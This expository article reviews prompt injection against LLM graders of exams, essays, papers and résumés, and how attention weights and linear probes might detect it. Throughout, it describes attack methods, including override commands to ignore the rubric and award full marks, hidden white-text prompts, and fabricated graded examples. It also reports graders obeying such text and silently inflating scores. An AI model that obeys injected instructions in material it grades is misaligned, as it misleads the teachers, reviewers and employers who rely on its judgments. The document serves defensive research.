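# Detecting prompt injection in language-model graders from attention and other internal signals

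## How a language model grades text, and what can be read inside it

A language-model grader is a large language model that scores, ranks or reviews text. Teachers use these graders on exam answers and essays. AI developers use them on the output of other models, and usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge". The text being graded, called the submission, normally comes from someone with an interest in the result. That person can add a sentence meant for the grader rather than a human reader, such as a claim that the rubric has changed and every answer now earns full credit. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and the added sentence is an injected instruction.

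A defender can search submissions for suspicious wording or measure what happens inside the grader as it processes them. A language model computes many intermediate numbers to produce each word, and some of them shift when a submission contains an instruction. An internal signal is a quantity that a detector computes from those numbers instead of from the written output. Such a signal might reveal an injected instruction, but even if it does so well, a low reading may not mean that the grade can be trusted. Both detecting injections and deciding whether to trust a grade depend on how a grading call works.

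### From rubric to score

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a grader as a function R = P(X, C), where X is the set of submissions, C is the context (instructions, criteria and perhaps some worked examples) and R is the result. With one submission, R is usually a score. With two it is a preference, and with more it is a ranking.

Before the model runs, ordinary software fills in a prompt template. In *Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026), the template for grading student answers starts with a line that gives the model the role of an expert instructor. The question, the student's answer, a reference answer and the scoring rubric follow in that order, with the rubric between two marker lines. Other graders use a different order. In *AcademiClaw* (2026), a benchmark in which students set tasks for AI agents,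 the submitted work comes last, after the rubric and the results of some automatic checks, and the software cuts it off at a size limit.

A tokenizer then splits the whole text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and this repeats until the reply is complete. *AcademiClaw* runs its grader at temperature 0, so the software always picks the most probable token. Li and colleagues kept each model's recommended settings, which can leave some randomness in the choice of tokens, so they graded every answer five times and averaged the results.

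Finally, the software must extract the score from the reply. *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, requires its grader to return a structured record with a score and a brief explanation, and clips the score to the allowed range. This prevents out-of-range scores, such as 9 out of 6, but not undeserved scores within the range.

The position of the score in the reply affects when to measure the grader's internals. The template in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) requires an integer from 0 to 9 and nothing else, so the first token after the prompt is the grade. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) also puts the score first, followed by a short justification. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026), the grader writes detailed feedback before the rating, so the rating depends on the feedback as well as the prompt. A measurement at the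 end of the prompt captures a score-first grader as it produces the grade, but comes a paragraph or more too early for a grader that writes feedback first.

### Why nothing marks the submission as data

The rubric and the submission enter the model as one sequence of tokens. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a learned list of numbers, in a single table. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that a token gets the same embedding whether it belongs to an instruction or to data, so the model has to infer the role from context. The word "award", for example, has the same embedding in the rubric and in a student's answer. Zverev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, an attack in which text from a web form ends up running as a database command. Conventional software guards against such attacks by keeping executable and non-executable content apart,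 but the standard language-model design has no built-in equivalent.

Templates use headings and marker lines to try to make up for this. But Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) observe in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that delimiters are themselves tokens. Whoever writes the submission can write delimiters too, so a student who guessed the format could add a second rubric with its own marker lines.

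Chat models also have role tags, which separate the operator's system message from the user's message, but these are of limited help in grading. *SaaSBench* and *AcademiClaw* both put the rubric and the submitted work in the same user message, so no role tag separates them. Even when a tag does separate two texts, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a text's style can outweigh its tag in the model's internal representation of who is speaking.

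Pant and colleagues turn the missing mark into a theorem. Take a vector from somewhere in the model and ask whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate that any method can reach is

½ (1 − TV),

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of vectors: 0 if they are identical, 1 if they do not overlap at all. Any overlap leaves some error. For raw embeddings the overlap is obvious, since rubrics and answers share a vocabulary. For vectors deeper in the model, after context has mixed in, Pant and colleagues assume overlap and do not prove it. The theorem therefore excludes a guarantee of perfect separation. It leaves open how small the error can get in practice, and a detector can be useful with a small one.

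Designers could build such a mark into the model. *ASIDE* does this by rotating the embedding of every data token by a fixed 90 degrees, then fine-tuning the model in the ordinary way so that it learns to use the difference. This requires software that can identify which tokens are data, and grading software can identify where the submission begins. On one set of injection tests from the StruQ benchmark, the average attack success rate across models was 45.6% with a conventional design and 28.1% with ASIDE.

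### Hidden states and the residual stream

The graders are transformers, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) summarizes their parts. Every token position has a vector, its hidden state, which begins as the token's embedding. This vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds the outputs of two blocks to it. The attention block brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward block then transforms the information at that position. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a shared communication channel between the layers.

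After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by one more matrix to get a number for each entry in the vocabulary, then normalises these numbers into probabilities. In a grader that answers with only an integer, the probabilities of "0" to "9" at this point are more or less the grade.

In these models, information flows only from earlier positions to later ones. Li and colleagues' template places the rubric after the student's answer, so the hidden states at the student's positions contain nothing from the rubric, but those at the rubric's positions can contain information from the student's text, including any injected instruction. A detector therefore cannot safely treat the rubric tokens as uncontaminated in prompts with this layout.

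### What an attention weight is

Each attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, every one with its own learned matrices. A head computes three vectors from each token's hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and the comparison yields the attention weights:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

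Q and K are the queries and keys stacked into matrices, and d is the length of each query or key. The product QKᵀ contains a score for how well each query matches each key, and dividing by √d keeps the scores in a moderate range. For each position, softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum, giving positive weights that add up to 1. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the result by one more matrix, and adds it to the hidden state at the current position.

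Suppose that the last token of a prompt has match values of 2 with a rubric token, 1 with a token of the student's answer and 0 with a token of the question. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If an injected instruction adds a fourth token that also has a match value of 2, the weights of the first three fall to 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, and the new token gets 0.40. The rubric token loses two fifths of its weight even though its match value is still 2. Because the weights always sum to 1, any additional text, whether honest or injected, takes weight from the other tokens.

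In words, a weight of 0.02 from the last token to a rubric token means that the rubric token supplies 2% of the mixture which that one head, in that one layer, computes for the last position. It does not mean that the rubric token accounts for 2% of the grade. Weights also leave out the size of the vectors they multiply, as Ferrando and colleagues note, so a small weight on a large vector can contribute more than a large weight on a small one. (How far attention weights show causes at all is a dispute of its own.)

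Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, measure attention from the last token of the prompt because it has the most direct influence on the output. For each head, they add up that token's attention weights on all the tokens of the original instruction. A model with 30 layers of 30 heads gives 900 such sums for a single prompt, and researchers reduce them in different ways. Li and colleagues average over all layers and heads and report one figure per sentence. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Guides the Agent?*, average over heads, give most weight to layers about two thirds of the way up, and measure from the tokens of the model's decision instead of from the end of the prompt. Two studies that both report "attention to the instructions" may therefore be measuring different quantities.

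### What a linear probe is

Attention weights describe where information comes from. A hidden state contains the information itself, in the form of some thousands of numbers with no labels on them. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from such a vector. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, use the simplest kind, a linear probe:

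z = w·h + b

The probe computes z = w·h + b, where h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a single learned number. The dot product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), then converts z into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, if the hidden state has only two numbers, h = (2, −1), and the probe has w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, then z = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the sigmoid gives 0.82.

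To train the probe, Dong and colleagues run the model on many labelled texts and record the hidden state just before the first output token. They then adjust w and b until the probe's probabilities fit the labels, without changing the language model. The models they study are agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. They label a text positive whenever the latest tool result contains an injected instruction, whether or not the agent obeys it, so the probe estimates whether injected text is present. If they had labelled the texts by whether the agent obeyed, the probe would estimate obedience instead. A linear probe that works well shows that the hidden state contains the information in an easily extracted form, but it doesn't show that the model acts on that information.

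### How to count a detector's errors

A probe or an attention measure gives each submission a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a submission counts as suspicious. For example, a detector might score nine submissions, giving 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 to the four that contain an injected instruction, and 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 to the five clean ones.

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags three of the four injected submissions (a true-positive rate of 75%) and one of the five clean ones (a false-positive rate of 20%). At 0.25 it flags all four injected submissions but also two clean ones, and at 0.75 it flags no clean submissions but misses two of the injected ones.

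AUROC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a random injected submission scores higher than a random clean one. The four injected and five clean submissions make 20 such pairs. The injected submission scores higher in 17 of them (five for the one that scored 0.9, five for 0.8, four for 0.6 and three for 0.3), so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

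When injections are rare, most of the submissions a detector flags can be clean, even if its AUROC is high. Gao and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.956 for detecting unauthorised actions by agents, with a true-positive rate of 93.4% at a false-positive rate of 6.7%. Suppose a detector for graders did equally well, and 10 of 1,000 submissions contained an injected instruction. It would catch about 9 of the 10 but also flag about 66 of the 990 clean submissions, so roughly seven of every eight flags would be wrong.

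### Who can take these measurements

All of this requires white-box access, the ability to read a model's weights and activations while it runs. Anyone who runs an open-weight grader on their own machines has this access, but a customer of a hosted model normally gets little more than the output text. For example, Li and colleagues attacked three hosted graders (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and two open-weight ones, and the attention they report comes from one of the open-weight models, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B.

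Companies that host closed models can read their own models' activations. Dong and colleagues mention classifiers at OpenAI and Anthropic that already do this to catch requests on harmful topics. Hung and colleagues suggest that a provider could share a summary figure, such as the total attention to the instructions, without revealing the rest. Until a provider does, a university that pays for a hosted grader cannot run these detectors on it.

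A partial workaround is to probe a different model. Dong and colleagues fed records of other models' work to the small open model Qwen3-8B and applied a probe to its hidden states. The probe detected injected text about as well as the probes they had trained on the other models themselves. The test involved agents and tool results, so the finding may not carry over to essays. If it does, an institution could run each submission through a small open model with such a probe before sending it to the hosted grader. This would indicate whether the submission contains an injected instruction, but not how the hosted grader responded to it.

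## What hidden instructions do to grades

To measure the effect of an injected instruction, researchers grade the same submission with and without it and compare the scores. They report either the attack success rate, usually the share of submissions whose score rose, or the average rise. These measures can give very different impressions. An instruction that adds a tenth of a point to every essay has a success rate of 100%, while one that raises one essay in twenty from zero to full marks has a success rate of 5%. Both measures also include some noise if the grader's settings allow randomness.

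### Exam answers and essays

The broadest test on student work comes from Li and colleagues. They took 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each, and ran them through five graders. Their imagined attacker is a student in an exam, who submits once and knows neither the questions nor the rubric nor the model, so the same injected text has to work on every question. They tried three kinds of text:

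- **Handwritten instructions.** These claim, for example, that the rubric has changed, or tell the grader to play a lenient teacher.
- **Machine-written instructions.** A second language model wrote these and revised them in light of the scores they earned on practice questions.
- **Fabricated graded examples.** These are 32 records, each with a question, an answer, a full score and a justification for it, whatever the quality of the answer. They contain no instruction at all.

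Overall, 56.9% of the attempts raised the score, but the graders differed greatly. The handwritten instructions raised every score on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, by 40% to 83% of the scale depending on the dataset. They raised 84% to 91% of scores on Gemini 3 Flash but fewer than 10% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the average score either fell or barely changed, so some of those increases may be noise.

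The fabricated examples were the most effective overall, and the only kind that had much effect on Claude. The machine-written instructions were weaker than the handwritten ones. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the attacking model received only a score, with no explanation of why an attempt failed.

A single injected sentence can greatly raise the scores that an unprotected grader gives. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models could help to grade Estonia's national exams. They also tested an injection in a side experiment that they call "not a systematic analysis". They drew 100 ninth-grade essays at random and added to each a sentence telling the grader, GPT-4.1, to ignore its instructions and give top marks. The grader scored nine criteria from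 0 to 3, each in a separate call, for a total out of 27.

Every essay gained at least 2 points, and the average gain was 6.43, with a maximum of 16. The average gain was more than twice the average difference between GPT-4.1's ordinary scores for that year group and the mean score of two human graders, which was 2.94 points. Those ordinary scores averaged just under 18, about 9 points below the maximum, so the sentence added roughly 70% of the points still available.

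Newer models did much better in a report from the Wharton School. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran roughly 40,000 grading trials on 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers. The graders scored five criteria from 0 to 2, for a total out of 10. The researchers tried a one-sentence instruction and a long, insistent paragraph, each at the beginning, middle or end of the paper, and repeated every combination ten times.

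Across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the injections raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of 10. Claude Opus 4.5's scores hardly changed, and GPT-5.2's changed too little to matter in practice. But Gemini 3 Pro's scores for the research papers rose by more than 10 percentage points when the injection was at the beginning or in the middle, though injections at the end had no effect.

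The older and smaller GPT-4o mini gained nearly 20 percentage points on average and was most vulnerable to the long paragraph at the end. The best position for an attacker therefore depends on the model, and the benefit of a longer text does too. The paragraph had more than twice the effect of the sentence on the three newer families, and up to six times the effect on GPT-4o mini.

Li and colleagues' 56.9% success rate is compatible with Wanjura and colleagues' average gain of 2.6 points because the studies measured different things. Li and colleagues counted any rise as a success, and their graders included two small open models and two of the cheaper commercial ones. Wanjura and colleagues averaged the size of the change over stronger models and tested only plain instructions. The results agree where the studies overlap, since Claude models mostly resisted plain instructions in both. Wanjura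 and colleagues' result is good evidence that a student can no longer expect much from telling a leading model to give full marks, but it doesn't show whether fabricated examples would work, because they did not test any.

### Hidden prompts in research papers

In the summer of 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia found text addressed to AI reviewers in preprints from 14 institutions in eight countries. The authors had hidden it from human readers, typically in white type. Superinteressante's *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações* adds that the journal Nature confirmed at least 18 cases. It also describes one paper with 186 words of instructions concealed after a full stop, including which strengths the model should emphasise and how it should play down any weakness.

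Some authors replied that they had set a trap for reviewers who were secretly using chatbots. According to Search Engine Journal, Zhicheng Lin, who analysed 18 of the manuscripts in *Communications of the ACM*, rejected this defence because the instructions consistently served the authors. A trap would tell the model to refuse the review, and these asked for praise. (Conference organisers really have set such traps, as The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports.)

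By November 2026, hidden prompts had appeared in published articles. Taylor & Francis retracted a paper from *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* after readers noticed a hidden prompt in its data availability statement. According to the retraction notice, quoted in Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*, the authors admitted adding the prompt when they revised the manuscript.

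Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes another case, which Nick Brown of Linnaeus University found by searching a preprint's PDF for the word "Ignore". The prompt was in a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph, and it was gone from the journal version. These cases show that authors tried to influence a grader, but not that they succeeded, since the reviewers may have been people who never saw the text.

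Controlled tests of how hidden instructions affect grades have had mixed results. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) added one of the crude prompts from the 2025 preprints, asking for a positive review with no negatives, to two papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected. They asked GPT-4o for a review and a rating out of 10, five times with the prompt and five times without.

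The two papers averaged 8.3 and 8 without the hidden prompt and 8.7 and 8 with it. Even with the prompt, the reviews listed weaknesses. The prompt had little effect because the model already scored both papers highly. Two papers are a tiny sample, and Collu and colleagues found the more elaborate prompts they wrote generally effective on 26 rejected papers. But the small test shows why a comparison with clean submissions is essential, since a paper with a hidden prompt may get a glowing review for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

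The highest success rate in this area comes from a July 2026 study by Federico Torrielli and colleagues. According to Search Engine Journal, they put 100 papers with hidden text through ChatGPT and Gemini and steered the review in a positive direction more than 98% of the time. Here too, how much of that is due to the hidden text depends on how often the two systems praise the same papers without it.

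In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers from two machine-learning conferences, with and without an injected instruction. They counted successes only among papers that the model had rated below 8 without the instruction. They hid the instruction with a doctored font, so that a human reader sees an ordinary line of text while software extracts the instruction.

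The instruction raised the scores of a substantial fraction of these papers to 8 or above, and the fraction varied sharply between model families. Scores in the clean reviews also varied. On a ten-point scale, Llama-3.3-70B rated papers from one conference 2.43 points higher than the human reviewers had, while GPT-5.4 rated those from another about half a point lower. When a grader's clean scores are already high, an injection can't raise them as much, which can make the grader look more robust than it is.

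### Résumés

Hiring is the only setting where real attempts have been counted on a large scale. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ for hidden text, such as white type on a white background. The search flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. A manual check confirmed about 86% of such flags.

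More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained only hidden professional content, such as lists of skills or requirements copied from a job advertisement. Based on the shares Zhang and colleagues report, only around 140 contained an instruction, or about one résumé in 1,400. Much of the press coverage treated the full 1% of applicants as giving instructions to an AI.

The timing also suggests that much of this is an old trick. In the dataset with the longest history, the rate was already 0.6% to 0.8% between 2019 and 2023, when applicants were mostly trying to fool keyword searches. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that the practice has increased noticeably over the past one to two years, which fits the rise in 2024 but not the decline since. They estimate that the number of cases in their other dataset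 is still growing, because the number of applications is growing. They had no data on hiring decisions, so they could not tell whether the hidden text helped anyone.

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which two models ranked ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job. The researchers added a sentence to a résumé that either ordered the model to rank the candidate above everyone else or simply stated that the candidate was exceptionally well qualified. When all ten candidates were equally experienced, the order moved a résumé up by 4.1 places on DeepSeek-V3.2 and the praise moved it up by 4.2. On GPT-4o mini, the order moved it up by 2.4 places and the praise by only 0.6.

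In a second test, five candidates had ten years of experience and the other five had five years. On DeepSeek-V3.2, the instruction moved a less experienced candidate up by 6.5 places on average. Only four of the candidate's rivals were equally inexperienced, so at least 2.5 of those places, on average, must have come from passing more experienced people. Baxi and colleagues say less experienced candidates occasionally overtake more experienced ones, which seems too mild for this model and instruction.

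The advantage shrinks as more candidates add the hidden sentence. In the pool of equals, the gain on DeepSeek-V3.2 approached zero once about 80% of the résumés contained it, because they cannot all be ranked first. There is no reason to expect the same effect when a grader scores each essay separately, since the essays are not competing for places.

A change in rank also doesn't necessarily change who gets an interview. *ResumeShield* (2026), a benchmark with nine ways of hiding text, therefore counts an attack as successful only if it changes the screening outcome.

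### Warnings and text classifiers

The easiest defence is to add a warning to the grading prompt. Li and colleagues wrote four versions. One was an instruction to treat everything between two markers as untrusted, another listed common tricks to disregard, a third restated the official rubric and score range, and the last combined all three. The warnings changed the scores of honest answers by less than 1%.

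The alternative is a guard model, a separate classifier that reads each submission before grading and rejects suspicious ones. The best that Li and colleagues tested was PIGuard, a model built to detect prompt injection. They compared it with the warnings by measuring how often an attack still succeeded:

| Grader | Handwritten instructions, with warning | Handwritten instructions, with PIGuard | Fabricated examples, with warning | Fabricated examples, with PIGuard |
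|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 6% | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 22% | 56% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 1% | 40% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23% | 4% | 84% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 7% | 73% | 18% |

Warnings helped some graders a lot and others barely at all. Llama-3.1-8B still followed the handwritten instructions 95% of the time, and on Qwen3-4B the fabricated examples succeeded about as often with the warning as without it. PIGuard did better in every row, but the comparison favors it because Li and colleagues assumed that every answer PIGuard flagged would receive the score it had earned without the injection. In practice, someone would have to remove the injected text and grade the answer again.

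PIGuard itself had high F1 scores: 0.963 on the handwritten instructions, 0.932 on the machine-written ones and 0.860 on the fabricated examples. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that contain an injection) and recall (another name for the true-positive rate), so it is high only if both are. F1 dropped across the three sets because recall fell from 0.939 to 0.880 to 0.781.

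When it flagged an answer, it was nearly always right, with a precision of at least 0.985, partly because a third to a half of the test answers contained an injection. Based on these figures, it wrongly flagged about one honest answer in 200. If only 10 of 1,000 answers contained fabricated examples, it would catch about 8 and also flag around 5 or 6 honest ones. A teacher could check those by hand, and a detector that reads the grader's internals would have to do better than this to be worth the effort.

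Other classifiers were far less reliable. Li and colleagues also tested a general-purpose guard model that works from a written description of what to look for. It caught 96% of the handwritten instructions, but only 6.5% of the machine-written ones and 3.3% of the fabricated examples.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they ran three general injection detectors on 10,000 real résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. PromptGuard caught 5 of the 100 and PromptArmor caught 7. DataSentinel caught 87, but it flagged more than 90% of all the résumés. A hidden list of programming languages reads exactly like a visible one, so a classifier given only the words can't tell them apart.

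Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by checking whether a person could see the text. Their cheaper detector searches for type that is tiny or matches the background, then uses a language model to judge whether the hidden passage looks like deliberate manipulation. It costs about a hundredth of a cent per résumé. A slower detector uses a vision model to compare the rendered page with the extracted text and find text that isn't visible on the page. About 93% of its flags were correct.

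For PDFs this is a strong defence that needs no access to the grader, and it should also work on white text in a research paper. It doesn't help when the injection is visible. A student who types an answer into an exam website has no need to hide an injection if no human will read the answer.

### Why fabricated examples are the hardest to catch

Most text classifiers are trained on attacks that tell the model to ignore its instructions or take on a new role. A fabricated example contains no such command, only a question, an answer, a score and a reason for the score. Many real grading systems include examples in this form to show the model what a 1 or a 3 looks like. The attack exploits the grader's tendency to follow these examples. After 32 examples in which poor answers get full marks, giving the next poor answer full marks fits the pattern.

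This also explains why warnings have so little effect here. Warning the grader to disregard commands in the student's answer doesn't cover this case, because the answer contains no commands. A broader warning to treat everything from the student as untrusted does cover the examples, but the grader still has to read the student's text closely to grade it, and it can pick up the pattern as it reads.

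PIGuard's detection rate also varied with the type of answer. With GPT-5 mini as the grader, it caught 96% of the fabricated examples in one set of school chemistry answers but only 51% in a set of general science answers.

This form of the attack is fairly easy to spot because a short science answer that comes with 32 other questions and answers is far too long. A simple length limit would stop it. The more general problem is that text can change a grade without giving an order. On DeepSeek-V3.2, a sentence of praise helped a résumé as much as a command did, and nearly all the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found was descriptive. A length limit wouldn't catch one extra sentence, and a classifier strict enough to flag self-praise would also flag many honest applicants.

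The main argument for looking inside the model is that an honest example supplied by the teacher and a fabricated one supplied by the student can be identical word for word. They differ in their source, which the grading software knows, and in their effect on the grade. Whether or not the student's text contains a command, it can affect the grade only by changing the numbers from which the grader computes its score. A detector that measured how much the grader drew its standards from the student's text rather than from the rubric might detect the attack without recognising its wording.

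This has not yet been shown for the hardest cases. Li and colleagues measured attention inside Qwen3-4B using a handwritten instruction, the kind that PIGuard already catches 94% of the time.

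## Present, recognised, followed, wrongly graded: four different events

A detector that reads a grader's internal signals could be picking up any of four events: the submission contains an injected instruction, the model recognises that text as suspicious, the grade changes because of it, or the grade is wrong. Each can happen without the others, so a detector that is good at finding one may be useless for finding another.

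### Definitions

Let a be the student's own answer, x the injected text, r the rubric and f the grader. Then f(a, r) is the grade for the answer alone, and f(a+x, r) is the grade for the answer with the injected text added.

*Presence* means that the submission contains x, whether or not a model has read it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt-injection attacks, also defines the injected text separately from the attack's success, which depends on whether the model's response meets the attacker's objective. Because models generate text with some randomness, the survey treats success as a probability.

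*Recognition* means that the model internally represents x as injected or suspicious. This state has no formula because researchers have to infer it.

*Influence* is the change that x makes to the grade:

f(a+x, r) − f(a, r)

The attacker in Li and colleagues' study looks for the single text x that maximises the sum of these differences over all questions and answers.

*Grade error* is the gap between the grade given and h(a), the grade that the work deserves under the rubric:

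f(a+x, r) − h(a)

Adding and subtracting f(a, r) splits the error into two parts:

f(a+x, r) − h(a) = [f(a+x, r) − f(a, r)] + [f(a, r) − h(a)]

The first bracket is the influence, and the second is the error the grader would have made without the injection. The two can cancel out. Suppose an answer deserves 2 out of 3, a harsh grader gives it 1, and an injection raises that to 2. The influence is +1 and the grade error is 0, so the student who cheated gets the correct grade. An honest student with the same answer gets 1, one point too low, and a perfect injection detector would not flag this error because there is no injection.

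### How large a change counts as influence

Rerunning a grader can change its grades. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the run unchanged, at temperature 0 and on a fixed model version. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but on average 21.2% of the individual outcomes switched between win, tie and loss.

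Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 of them in favor of the same model. If that model's answers in the second run had contained an injection that had no effect, a researcher who counted every improvement as a success would still have reported a success rate of about 11%.

Newer graders also give inconsistent grades to the same work. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark that sets AI agents open research problems, two models each graded the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of the submissions the same overall grade all four times, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%.

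The injected text therefore counts as influencing the grader only if it changes the score by more than the score varies between repeated runs. Suppose a grader scores an answer 2, 2, 3, 2 and 2 in five runs without the injected text, and 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 with it. The averages are 2.2 and 2.4, but the difference is a single extra 3, and the answer also got a 3 once without the injected text.

Yorke accounts for outcomes that change even when the instructions stay the same. When new judging instructions put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes differed from those under the default instructions. But rerunning the default instructions changed 21.2% of outcomes, and rerunning the new ones changed 19.3%. Subtracting the average of these two rates leaves 6.7 percentage points that the new instructions can explain. The same calculation would work for injections, with clean and injected submissions in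 place of the two sets of instructions.

Close outcomes also change more often between runs. In Yorke's reruns, 43% of the outcomes that started as exact ties changed, compared with about 5% of those with the widest margins. An essay on the border between two grades therefore needs its own repeated runs, because an average over the whole class will understate how much its grade varies.

Both grades must also come from the same version of the model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that an upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale, a larger shift than many injections cause.

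### Why the deserved grade must come from outside the grader

Using the grader's average grade over many runs on the clean answer as h(a) would make the second bracket of the formula zero by construction. Every grade given without an injection would then count as correct on average, however harsh or lenient the grader is.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, two models' scores correlated equally well with human scores but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Averaging repeated calls made each model's scores more stable but no more accurate. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a study of handwritten university exams, therefore measures agreement with a human expert separately from consistency across regradings.

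In practice, h(a) is a human judgment. For two of their four datasets, Li and colleagues used the grade on which two expert graders agreed, and a third settled disputes. How well this works depends on the rubric's criteria. In *Into the Unknown*, scientists assessed AI-written papers that followed up their own work. The automatic grader agreed with all 41 of their judgments on whether a paper had met its stated goal. It agreed with only about 69% of the criticisms of scientific quality and impact that its rubric covered. If experts would disagree about a piece of work, h(a) is better treated as a range, and a grade inside that range shouldn't count as an error.

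### Ignored injections, and why silence reveals little

If the grader gives the same grade with and without x, x was present but did not influence the grade. It is much harder to tell whether the grader recognised x as an attack. It may have recognised the attack and ignored it, or taken x for an odd but harmless part of the essay.

A model's written output rarely shows whether it recognised an injection. In Wanjura and colleagues' trials, the newer models mentioned an injection only 1.4% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, whose grades hardly changed, mentioned one in 0.1% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro, whose grades changed most among the newer models, did so in just under 3%. Claude may have recognised injections without mentioning them, or resisted them without recognising them, and its output doesn't show which.

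Graders may sometimes not mention an injection because it tells them not to. The long paragraph that Wanjura and colleagues injected ended by telling the grader to give full points without mentioning the message. The newer models mentioned it in 0.6% of trials, compared with 2.3% for the one-sentence version. The two texts differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the models were following that instruction. A defender's instructions can also keep a grader from mentioning an injection. One of Li and colleagues' warnings tells the grader to discard any manipulation silently.

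A model that mentions the injected text may not have recognised it as an attack. In successful attacks, Li and colleagues found explanations such as "following your updated instruction, I assign a higher score". The model had registered the instruction but apparently treated it as legitimate. A teacher who reads that sentence can still tell that an injection is present and probably affected the grade.

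### An answer that already has full marks

If an answer earns 3 out of 3 on its merits, the influence is zero even if the model obeys the command, because honest grading would give the same score. Wanjura and colleagues anchored their scores towards the middle of the scale to leave room for increases.

A detector that uses a model's internal signals to tell whether it followed an injected instruction could correctly flag a submission whose grade is right. The school may still want to talk to the student, but it has no reason to change the grade.

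### Injected answers that the grader marks down

Injections sometimes backfire. In three of the conditions that Li and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave significantly lower average scores to answers with an injected command. The drops were 5.7% to 7.5% of the score range, or roughly a fifth of a point on a scale from 0 to 3.

*MMReview* (2025), a benchmark for automated peer review, found something similar when it added a command in capital letters to 176 papers, telling the model to write a positive review with no negatives. Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its score for 45 papers (25.6%) and raised it for 21 (11.9%). Random variation should lower and raise scores about equally often, so a split this uneven would be unlikely by chance. DeepSeek-R1 lowered 40 scores and raised 28, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

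Whether a lower score is a penalty or an error depends on the rules. If the rubric doesn't cover manipulation, h(a) is the grade for the student's own work, so a grader that lowers an otherwise correct score makes an error. If the rules prescribe a penalty, the deserved grade includes it, and h must too. One of Li and colleagues' warnings contains such a rule, but it covers only the clearest case: answers that are empty or purely adversarial get the lowest score.

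A lower score is weak evidence that the grader recognised the injection. An irrelevant sentence in capital letters makes an essay worse, and a rubric that rewards clear writing could justify a small deduction for it.

An unannounced deduction of a fifth of a point is a poor sanction because the student doesn't know about it and can't appeal, and its size has no connection to the offence. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, treats prompt injection by authors as an abuse of peer review, for which its rules allow desk rejection (rejection without review). That keeps the sanction separate from the rating. Without such a rule, it makes more sense to count a lower grade as an error.

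### Quoted commands and fabricated examples

A student may quote a typical command in an essay about prompt injection. The words can be identical to those of an attack, but the student presents them to the reader as an example, so no injection is present.

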